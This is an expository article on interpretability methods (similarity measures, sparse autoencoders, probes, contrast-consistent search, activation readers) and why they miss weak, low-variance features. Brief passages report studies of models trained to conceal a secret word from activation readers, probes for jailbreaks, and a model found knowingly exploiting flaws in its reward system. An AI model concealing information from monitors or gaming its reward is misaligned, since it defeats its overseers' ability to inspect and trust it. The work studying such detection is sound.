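Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested how well similarity measures detect the loss of small principal components in BERT. They deleted components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained probes to classify the sentiment of sentences from what remained. They counted the loss as detected once the measured distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the distance between BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA did not detect the loss until 97% of the components were gone. By then, probe accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA, at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

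Newer comparisons show the same insensitivity. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that reducing activations to their top 300 components left CKA at 0.972 for vision models and 0.993 for language models. The discarded components may still be important despite these high values.

Variants of these measures change the weighting. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a version of CKA that can emphasise local, nonlinear structure, much as t-SNE does. It also describes SVCCA, which keeps only the top principal components of each layer and then applies CCA. The weak feature b therefore counts as much as a if SVCCA keeps it, and not at all otherwise.

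### Different scores for equivalent codes

RSA and CKA can also make equivalent networks look different, for a reason unrelated to weak features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a simple example with four units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction, and its response falls to zero as the input turns 90 degrees away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ. A linear readout can recover the input perfectly for every φ.

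The similarities between inputs still depend on φ. For four test inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the dot product between neighbouring inputs is sin φ cos φ. When φ is 0, each input activates a different unit, so the dot product is 0. When φ is 45 degrees, each input activates two units and shares one with each neighbour, which raises the dot product to 0.5. Rotating the preferred directions therefore does more than rotate the activation vectors in their four-dimensional space, so RSA shows a difference even though the function is the same.

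Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in 1,000 autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) trained on rotated copies of a handwritten character. CKA between two networks fell sharply as the difference between their φ values grew, with a correlation of −0.91. The error in reproducing the images showed no clear relationship to φ.

The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. With units tuned as broadly as in the example, the similarity between inputs varies by up to 0.5 for four units but only by about 0.025 for 16. Training can undo this benefit, though. In some simulations, 15 units aligned along just four directions, and in others all but four became inactive. The equivalence also holds only for tasks that treat all rotations alike, and object recognition probably doesn't. Therefore, neither low nor high similarity between two networks proves whether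 they compute the same things.

### The case for using variance

An analysis that ignored variance would have the opposite problem, because it would give noise as much weight as the features. If an analyst rescales the noisy two-feature layer so that every direction has the same variance, features a and b each account for only 1% of the total, and the other 98% is noise. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about their small network, where the last hidden layer has 64 dimensions but produces only two outputs. At most two dimensions can affect those outputs, so the other 62 are irrelevant to the network's behaviour.

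In tests on BERT, PWCCA was the most sensitive to deleted components, but it was also highly sensitive to random starting weights. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Ding and colleagues also tested how well each measure's distances tracked differences in probe accuracy on the sentiment task. When the layers differed in depth and starting weights, the rank correlation was 0.91 for CKA and 0.83 for PWCCA. When they differed in starting weights and in how many components had been deleted, it was 0.75 for CKA and 0.87 for PWCCA. The Procrustes distance did well in both cases, at 0.89 and 0.86.

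Low-variance differences between networks can be informative, although many are not. Ding and colleagues examined 100 BERT models that performed similarly on familiar data but very differently on a harder test of sentence understanding. The differences in accuracy correlated more strongly with PWCCA distances (rank correlation 0.57) than with CKA distances (0.46).

High-variance components also capture much of what a network computes. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied AlexNet, an early image classifier, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. In most of its layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units. In one layer, explaining 80% of the variance took 42 components but 2,782 units. On average, people also found images of what the components represented easier to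 interpret than those for units.

This is good evidence for studying the top components before the most active units. It is weaker evidence for ignoring the remaining components, because the comparison is between components and units. Salfati found that GPT-2's predictions deteriorated badly even when the retained components covered 95% of the variance. Variance is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but a feature's absence from the top components is little evidence that the network doesn't use it.

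Lampinen and colleagues also regard the similarity scores as partly correct, since networks trained on both tasks resemble easy-task networks in part because they perform the same easy computation. But it is a mistake to infer that the networks trained on both tasks compute nothing else.

### Computing on encrypted activations

All these summaries would fail if a network computed with encrypted activations. For example, suppose a system assigns each of four bits a secret random bit as its key, and flips the bits whose keys are 1. Without the keys, the encrypted bits are indistinguishable from coin tosses. But their parity equals the parity of the original bits, flipped if the keys have odd parity. The system can therefore compute the parity of the encrypted bits, and anyone with the keys can use it to recover the parity of the original bits.

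This trick works for parity but not for every calculation. Homomorphic encryption, which Lampinen and colleagues use as a thought experiment, extends the idea to any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. PCA, RSA, CKA and regression would then reveal nothing useful about the hidden values, even with more weight on low-variance directions.

Trained networks are unlikely to use homomorphic encryption. It is slow, and it would use up some of a network's limited units and layers without reducing the error, because ordinary training rewards correct outputs, not secrecy. A network would also have to decrypt its results before the final layer, which typically computes only weighted sums. Earlier layers are less constrained and can hold features in forms that a linear probe cannot read, but these forms need not resemble encryption.

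## What do sparse autoencoders leave out?

Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give every feature in superposition its own direction, because it learns a dictionary with many more directions than the layer has dimensions and describes each activation vector using only a few of them. But SAE training still rewards low squared error and restricts how much of the dictionary the SAE can use at once, both of which make the SAE less likely to capture weak features.

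### The encoder, the dictionary and the loss

An SAE encodes an activation vector h as a list of coefficients z, then decodes z into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_dec from the activation, multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc to get one number per dictionary entry, adds a bias to each number and sets negative ones to zero. These are the coefficients. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, usually a direction of length one. The decoder multiplies each entry by its coefficient, sums the results and adds b_dec back. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for a layer with 2,304 dimensions, with between 80 and 320 non-zero coefficients per token.

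A dictionary this large could reproduce h in countless ways, most of them useless for finding features. The traditional loss therefore adds a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, to the squared reconstruction error:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Training minimises the average of L over many activation vectors. A larger λ gives a sparser description but a less accurate one.

### How the penalty removes weak features

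Suppose the dictionary already contains exactly the right direction for a feature, orthogonal to everything else in the layer. If the feature has strength s on some input, only its coefficient c remains to be chosen. The best choice minimises

(s − c)² + λc, with c ≥ 0

The slope of this expression is −2(s − c) + λ, which is zero at c = s − λ/2. If s is at most λ/2, the expression only increases as c rises from zero, so the best coefficient is zero.

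The penalty thus subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every feature whose coefficient stays above zero, an effect called shrinkage. In the two-feature layer, h = 3a·u + 0.3b·v + noise, a has strength 3 and b has strength 0.3. (Coefficients cannot be negative, so each feature can use one entry for +1 and another for −1.) With λ = 0.6, the coefficient for a falls to 2.7 and the coefficient for b falls to zero. Ignoring the noise, the reconstruction still explains 98% of the variance. Undoing the shrinkage of a would raise this to 99% without recovering any of b.

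How often a feature is active affects whether it gets an entry when the dictionary has too few for all the features, although it does not change this threshold. An entry for a feature of strength s that is active in a fraction p of inputs lowers the average loss by p(s − λ/2)². With λ = 0.2, an entry for a feature of strength 3 that is active in 1% of inputs lowers the loss about twice as much as an entry for a feature of strength 0.3 that is always active. Features that are both weak and rare are the most likely to be left out.

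### TopK, JumpReLU and other variants

Newer SAEs mostly avoid penalising the size of the coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets every coefficient below a learned threshold to zero, and its loss penalises the number of non-zero coefficients. For a single feature with a perfect dictionary entry, the best solutions are:

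| SAE | The feature survives if | Its coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | s > λ/2 | s − λ/2 |
| JumpReLU | s² > λ | s |
| TopK | s is among the k largest | s |

In theory, the two newer designs remove shrinkage. However, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, were still about 10% shorter than the original vectors. Both designs also still favor strong features. A JumpReLU SAE drops b once λ reaches 0.09, and a TopK SAE drops it whenever k other features have larger coefficients.

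Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could recover known features from synthetic activations. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and a fourth design recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In the same test, BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

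These results show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning the right dictionary, even when the activations are sparse sums of features. The simulation may be unrealistic in other ways, since its feature directions are random and its features occur independently.

### The unexplained remainder

Variance explained can be especially misleading when one direction dominates a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which the first principal component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. The cause is massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Let w₁ be the first component's share of the variance. Because SAEs reconstruct this component almost perfectly, the fraction of the remaining variance they leave unexplained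 is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the unexplained fraction of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

The dominant component also uses up coefficients. On tokens with massive activations, TopK SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 coefficients for entries at least slightly aligned with that component. Delisle and Tan therefore removed the component before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Many released SAEs avoid most of the problem by normalising activations or excluding extreme ones. In Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the two measures of unexplained variance differ by only a few per cent.

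Engels and colleagues examined what the error consists of. They ran Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on 300 passages, collected about 247,000 activation vectors, and fitted linear regressions to predict an SAE's error vector h − ĥ from the activation h. On held-out activations, the regressions explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Predictions of the error's squared length were more accurate, with an R² of 70–95% for most SAEs.

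An SAE that misses a linear feature should produce this kind of predictable error. If it drops b, its error includes 0.3b·v, which a regression can recover by projecting h onto v. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, but the predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as h. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same analysis to SAEs trained for a single domain and also hypothesises that a significant portion of the error comes from linear features the SAE has not learned.

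The nonlinear part of the error, which linear regression could not predict, by contrast stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn.

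Larger dictionaries therefore help only up to a point. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where a dictionary with m entries leaves a fraction 0.186 + 2.708m^(−0.317) unexplained. By this formula, expanding the dictionary from 16,000 entries to a million lowers the unexplained fraction from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary would lower it below 18.6%. But this limit is an extrapolation, and a different method might leave less unexplained.

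The remainder also affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction as the model ran, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which researchers traced how a small model makes verbs agree with their subjects, using SAE entries as the circuit's components. Removing the SAE errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the circuit depended on activity that its labelled components did not describe.

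### SAE features against plain probes

Reconstruction error does not show which features are missing. A more direct test compares how well a classifier can predict a known property from SAE coefficients and from the original activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports such a comparison for a transformer trained on chess moves, where the board state provides the right answers. Classifying each board property with its best single SAE entry gave an average score of 0.48, while linear probes on the activations scored 0.98. The model had encoded the board, but the dictionary often had no entry that matched a given property.

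In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs from language models on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average coefficients differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

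The team picked the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measured its test performance, so that the test results couldn't influence the choice. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly reduced average performance under normal conditions, even though the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 datasets. Adding them also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when training data was mislabelled and, in most cases, when test data differed from the training data. In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team writes that early advantages for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

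Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model and tested them on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect even on these. Probes using a single SAE entry could not fit even the training data well. Probes using about 20 entries could, but they generalised less well to the unfamiliar prompts than the linear probes did. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

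The probe may have failed because the information was spread over more entries than it was allowed to use, so these failures do not prove that the SAE discarded anything. Smith and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes on the full reconstruction ĥ. The new probes did worse than probes on h, so the reconstruction had lost some information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues describe the gap as significant in their summary and slight in their discussion.

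Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts, unless harmful intent is not a concept the model uses. Another commenter similarly suggested that the model may use a slightly different concept from the one in the labels, and that a supervised probe will fit the labels anyway.

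SAEs were useful for finding unexpected patterns. One entry that separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could often detect such flaws in the data too. The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but still recommended SAEs for exploring data and generating hypotheses.

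Better probing scores would not show that the dictionary is correct either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting values. On a test of classifying concepts from single entries, these SAEs scored 0.69 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. On how well a language model could describe what each entry responds to, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90. Training the directions still matters for some purposes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a test on GPT-2 in which researchers tried to control a specific behaviour by editing a few entries, and random dictionaries did much worse than trained ones.

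### Features of the activations or of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation finds features that describe the activations efficiently, which may differ from those the network uses in its computations. For example, the two networks from earlier have identical activations in the two-feature layer they share, but one uses only b and the other only a. An SAE trained on those activations cannot learn which feature each network uses.

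A sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a network represents a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with one entry per object needs only one active entry at a time, whereas an SAE with separate entries for colours and shapes needs two. The L1 penalty is also lower with one entry per object. If colour and shape have orthogonal directions and strength 1, the active coefficient is √2, or about 1.41, while the coefficients for separate entries add up to 2.

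Some structure in the activations may also be a by-product of computation. For example, a layer could approximate x² with ten ReLU units, and the next layer could use only the one combination of them that gives the answer. The other nine dimensions would still vary with x, and an SAE might learn entries for them. Those entries could look interpretable because they would respond to sensible inputs.

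The proposed remedies take the network's later computations into account when training the SAE. End-to-end training inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the network and penalises changes to the final output. In the network that uses only b, the SAE would then have to preserve b, however little variance it has, and could ignore a. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a case in which the direction of highest variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 entries for this direction, while one trained end to end used two.

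Transcoders replace a computation instead of a set of activations. They learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of coefficients, so training does not reward them for keeping input features that the layer ignores. But training usually minimises squared error in the layer's output, which can again favour high-variance output features. Cross-layer transcoders predict the outputs of several later layers at once. In an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence in the resulting circuit diagrams still passed through error terms, compared with 63% for transcoders trained on single layers. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why one token attends to another.

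Other researchers try to decompose the network's weights into simple components, only a few of which matter for any given input. So far, they have applied this method to models with up to about 100 million parameters. In the largest test, on a language model with 67 million parameters, a deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

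## How can a weak feature be decoded?

An analyst with labelled examples can search for a feature directly instead of relying on a summary to preserve it. A linear probe does this by comparing the projection w·h with a threshold, and there are several ways to choose the weights w. Nearly all of them work for a strong feature, but for a weak one the choice can determine whether the probe decodes the feature almost perfectly or no better than chance.

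### Difference of means and the linear discriminant

The simplest choice is the difference of means, w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activation vectors with and without the feature. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adds a correction:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary around their class average. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides the component along each eigenvector of Σ by the variance along that eigenvector. LDA therefore gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to class.

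A difference-of-means probe can fail to decode a weak feature whose direction overlaps with a stronger one's. This happens in the two-feature layer, h = 3a·u + 0.3b·v + noise, if every entry of u is still 0.1 but v has 0.1 in 60 units and −0.1 in the other 40, which gives u and v a cosine of 0.2. The class averages for b differ by 0.6v, so the probe projects h onto v, and the result is 0.6a + 0.3b plus noise. The sign of this projection follows a, so a threshold of 0 decodes b at chance. Moving the threshold to 0.6 raises accuracy to 75%, the highest any threshold can reach.

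Within each class, a gives the activations a variance of 9 along u, and noise adds a variance of 0.0025 in every direction. LDA solves the problem because its formula gives a w proportional to v − 0.2u (to three decimal places), which is v with its component along u removed. In the projection onto this w, a contributes less than 0.001 and b contributes 0.288, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.049, so the probe misreads b about twice in a billion trials.

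Removing u also removes part of v, which weakens the signal. If the cosine between u and v is c, the signal-to-noise ratio is multiplied by √(1 − c²). This factor is 0.98 for a cosine of 0.2 but 0.44 for a cosine of 0.9, which would raise the error to 0.4%.

The difference of means can fail even when u and v are orthogonal. In a training set of n examples, a will by chance equal +1 slightly more often in one class than in the other. This imbalance adds a component along u to the estimated direction, with a standard deviation of 6/√n. A component of 0.06 is enough to make the projection follow a instead of b. With 10,000 examples the standard deviation is 0.06, so about a third of such training sets would produce a useless probe. An analyst who knows about a can prevent this by balancing its values across the classes, for example with pairs of sentences that differ only in b.

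### Sample size and ridge regularisation

LDA has to estimate Σ from data, and for 100 units that means 5,050 separate variances and covariances. With few examples, some directions appear to vary much less than they really do. Because LDA divides by these underestimates, it gives those directions large weights and amplifies their noise.

The effect is small when the signal is six times the noise, but not when the two are equal. Take the layer with orthogonal u and v again and raise the noise in each unit to 0.3. A standard approximation for normally distributed data gives these errors for b:

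| Training examples | Error of LDA |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 16% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 200 | 28% |
| 110 | 41% |

The usual remedy is ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights. With labels y of +1 and −1, a ridge probe minimises the average of

(y − w·h)² + α‖w‖²

With α = 0 and enough data, this gives the same direction as LDA. To see what the penalty does, it helps to use the formula in Modell (2026), *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, where the ridge solution is (D² + λI)⁻¹Dy. The matrix D holds the singular values of the data, and y is the target in matching coordinates. Without the penalty λ, the solution would be D⁻¹y, so the penalty multiplies each coefficient by d²/(d² + λ). Since each d² is a variance multiplied by the number of examples, the factor for the principal direction with variance λᵢ is

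λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

In the original layer, with noise of 0.05, α = 1 keeps 90% of the coefficient along u and about 8% of the coefficient along v. (Many software packages penalise the sum of the squared errors instead of their average. With 10,000 examples, a setting of 1 then corresponds to α = 0.0001.)

This shrinkage is harmless if v is the only direction that predicts the label, because w still points along v and the sign of the projection is unchanged. It becomes a problem when a stronger direction also predicts the label. Suppose a and b happen to agree in 75% of the training examples. Without a penalty, the probe still learns to read b from v. With α = 1, a contributes 0.42 to the probe's output and b only 0.07, so the sign of the output follows a. The probe's accuracy for b is 75% on similar data, which looks like moderate success, but it drops to chance when a and b are independent. The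 same happens for any α above about 0.14.

With a very large penalty, the ridge probe becomes the difference of means. In the layer where u and v overlap, the probe therefore predicts b correctly when α is small, but its output tracks a instead once α exceeds about 8.6.

Rescaling every principal component to the same variance can remove the bias, because the penalty then shrinks all directions equally. But the penalty also suppresses the 98 directions that contain only noise less than before. An analyst looking for a weak feature has to balance these risks by testing several penalties on held-out data, preferably data in which the strong features do not predict the label.

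### Features that no single direction can read

A linear probe also fails, whatever its penalty, if the feature is not encoded linearly. Suppose the projection onto some direction takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 equally often, with its sign encoding one feature and its size another. A linear probe can easily decode the sign. But the average projection is zero whether the size is 1 or 3, so for the second feature the difference of means is zero, and both LDA and ridge regression give the direction no weight. Squaring the projection makes the second feature perfectly decodable.

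A quadratic probe can find such codes because it scores an activation vector by a weighted sum of its entries and all their squares and products. There are 5,050 squares and products for 100 units, and 8.4 million for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Analysts can reduce this number by first keeping only the top principal components, but that may discard a weak feature.

Other features need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be separable in this sense, but a circle is not, because knowing one coordinate restricts the other. They grouped similar entries in sparse autoencoder dictionaries and found circles for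 the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in a group's second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was active.

A linear probe can decode a circular feature if it is trained on the right target. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle and numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. A linear regression from a day's two coordinates to its number explains only 66% of the variance in that number, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but their numbers differ by six. A linear regression to the sine and cosine of the day's angle fits perfectly.

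Usually nobody knows the right target in advance, so Modell developed a probe that learns it together with the weights. For a concept with value z, such as a release year, the Manifold Probe looks for a function f and weights w that minimise the sum of

(f(z) − w·h − c)²

where c is a constant. One penalty discourages large weights, and another discourages an f that bends sharply. Fixing the variance of f at 1 rules out the trivial solution f = 0. The probe then looks for another function uncorrelated with those it has already found, and so on. Finally, it regresses the activations on these functions to find the directions that encode them. The functions come out in order of how well the activations predict them, not how much variance they explain, so a weak feature can in principle rank high.

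Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most predictable function was close to the release year, but the model also encoded other functions that separated the decades after a rotation. For 17,381 US place names, the most predictable function was easier to predict than latitude or longitude, and many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

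The theory behind the method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activations, which may not be true of real data. Modell estimates that the method could need tens of thousands of examples for large models. With fewer examples, it may be necessary to run PCA first, which risks discarding weak features.

### Searching without labels

Sometimes there are no reliable labels, for example when researchers want to know whether a model represents a statement as true and they do not know the truth themselves. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), replaces labels with a logical constraint. It turns each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". A probe assigns a probability p to each, and training minimises the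 average of

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term of the CCS loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "yes". Across six models and ten datasets, CCS was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

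Truth satisfies the constraint, but so do many other properties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. It only has to give x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. In their experiments, when they added one of two random words to each film review, CCS often sorted the reviews by the random word instead of by sentiment. When the prompt included a character's opinion, the probe often predicted that opinion.

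The proof does not show which of the many solutions training will find, but the two-feature layer suggests an answer. Let the activations be 3a·u + 0.3b·v for x⁺ and the exact negative for x⁻, ignoring noise. Both a and b then satisfy the constraint perfectly. A weight vector of length 1 along u gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and a loss of 0.002, while one of the same length along v gives 0.57 and 0.43 and a loss of 0.18. For small weights the loss is approximately (1 − |w·h|)/4, so it falls ten times as fast towards u as towards v, and training will find a unless something else favours b.

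Burns and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which takes the top principal component of the differences between the paired activations. This method, which explicitly depends on variance, did almost as well as CCS. Both methods benefit from the pairing, because subtraction removes everything the two statements share. A weak feature can therefore dominate the differences if little else changes within a pair, but the researcher has to choose pairs that isolate it. The Jacobian lens avoids labels by instead reading activations along directions tied to words the model is disposed to output.

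### Language models that read activations

A probe extracts only the information it was trained to extract, so researchers have trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Barez and colleagues explain that an early version, called LatentQA, is trained on activations paired with questions and answers. If these data are too few or too uniform, a model trained on them may memorise superficial matches between activations and answers.

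Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on about a million examples of three kinds. The readers answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts, and predicted the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. To insert an activation vector v into the reader, the team added it to the reader's own activation h at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same length:

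h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This scaling discards the length of v, so the reader cannot recover a feature encoded only in the length. The proportions within the vector stay the same. In the two-feature layer, b's contribution would still be about a tenth as long as the whole vector, and the method gives it no extra weight.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the readers on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The readers named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The readers were less accurate on facts about fictional people that other models had learned through further training. Using activations from a prompt with only the person's name, readers for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, although the models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly. The readers may have missed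 the information, or the models may not have retrieved it from their weights when given only the name.

These experiments concern information that is absent from the text, but such information need not have little variance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a somewhat closer test, in which a reader for a Qwen model was given three classification tasks that it had not seen in training. It scored 92.5% on identifying languages, 85.3% on news topics and 84.1% on whether a word was singular or plural, where guessing would score 50%. Grammatical number had relatively little variance in the small transformers of Lampinen and colleagues, so its lower score suggests that weak features may be harder to decode. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and a proper test would change only a feature's variance.

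Training can also make a reader miss information that a probe still finds. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained 20 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to conceal one of five words, and then trained a reader on the activations of each. In the group with the clearest results, a reader trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Readers trained on models with a different hidden word did so 71% of the time, and readers trained on a model with the same hidden word only 35%. The word could still be decoded from activations inside these last readers, so the information had reached them but did not make it into their answers. One plausible explanation is that the word was present throughout their training, so it could not help them tell one answer from another.

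Some decoding failures occur only because the threshold for answering "yes" is in the wrong place. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that one reader got exactly 50% of its answers right when asked whether a model was being sycophantic, mostly because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked a positive case above a negative one 83% of the time. On narrow tasks, readers with extra training still did no better than simple linear probes. Bauer and colleagues recommend readers mainly for open-ended questions, and suggest asking each question repeatedly because readers often invent details. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Accepting an answer only if at least eight out of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that standard.

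Natural language autoencoders describe an activation vector without being asked a question about it (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One language model writes a description of the vector, and another reconstructs the vector from the description. Training rewards a low squared error in the reconstructions, which explain 60–80% of the variance. The same objective makes sparse autoencoders neglect weak features, so the descriptions may leave these features out too.

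Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the method may be able to read nonlinear codes that probes and sparse autoencoders miss. In one test, it helped an automated investigator discover that a model was knowingly exploiting flaws in its reward system, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of general data did not. But its descriptions often capture the general theme but contain wrong details.

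Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this weakness in one released autoencoder, using the reconstructing model to judge how well descriptions matched the original activation. The model ranked the correct description above a description of a different conversation's activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a version of the correct description with one false claim, the model ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance with 35 cases. Denamganaï attributes the failure to training that never compares rival descriptions. Squared error may also contribute, because changing a single detail usually moves the reconstruction very little. The study is a single-author draft and assumes the autoencoder's own descriptions are correct.

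### Controls

A powerful decoder can succeed even when a layer doesn't represent the feature in a usable form, because the decoder may compute the feature itself. Suppose a layer stores only four bits, each along a separate direction. A linear probe cannot read their parity, but a small neural network trained as a probe can learn the right answer for each of the 16 combinations. Its success would show that the layer contains the bits, but it would not show that the original network has computed their parity.

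Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Alongside the real task, they trained probes on a control task with arbitrary answers. For parts of speech, they assigned each word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could do well only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear and nonlinear probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the nonlinear ones were much better at the control task and therefore much less selective.

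A control task for the four bits would assign a random answer to each combination, which can be done in 65,536 ways. A linear probe can reproduce only 1,882 of these assignments, while a network with one hidden unit per combination can reproduce them all. If a nonlinear probe learns random assignments as easily as parity, its success on parity is no evidence that the layer represents parity. If a linear probe reads parity but fails on most random assignments, the network has probably already computed parity, although showing that it uses the result requires an intervention.

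Making a probe more selective can make it less sensitive to weak features. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did little to make nonlinear probes more selective but that other forms of regularisation helped. A ridge penalty reduces a probe's capacity to memorise, but it suppresses low-variance directions most. An analyst who raises the penalty until the probe fails the control task may therefore lose the feature too. It is safer to limit memorisation with a simpler probe or to test on combinations that the probe never saw in training.

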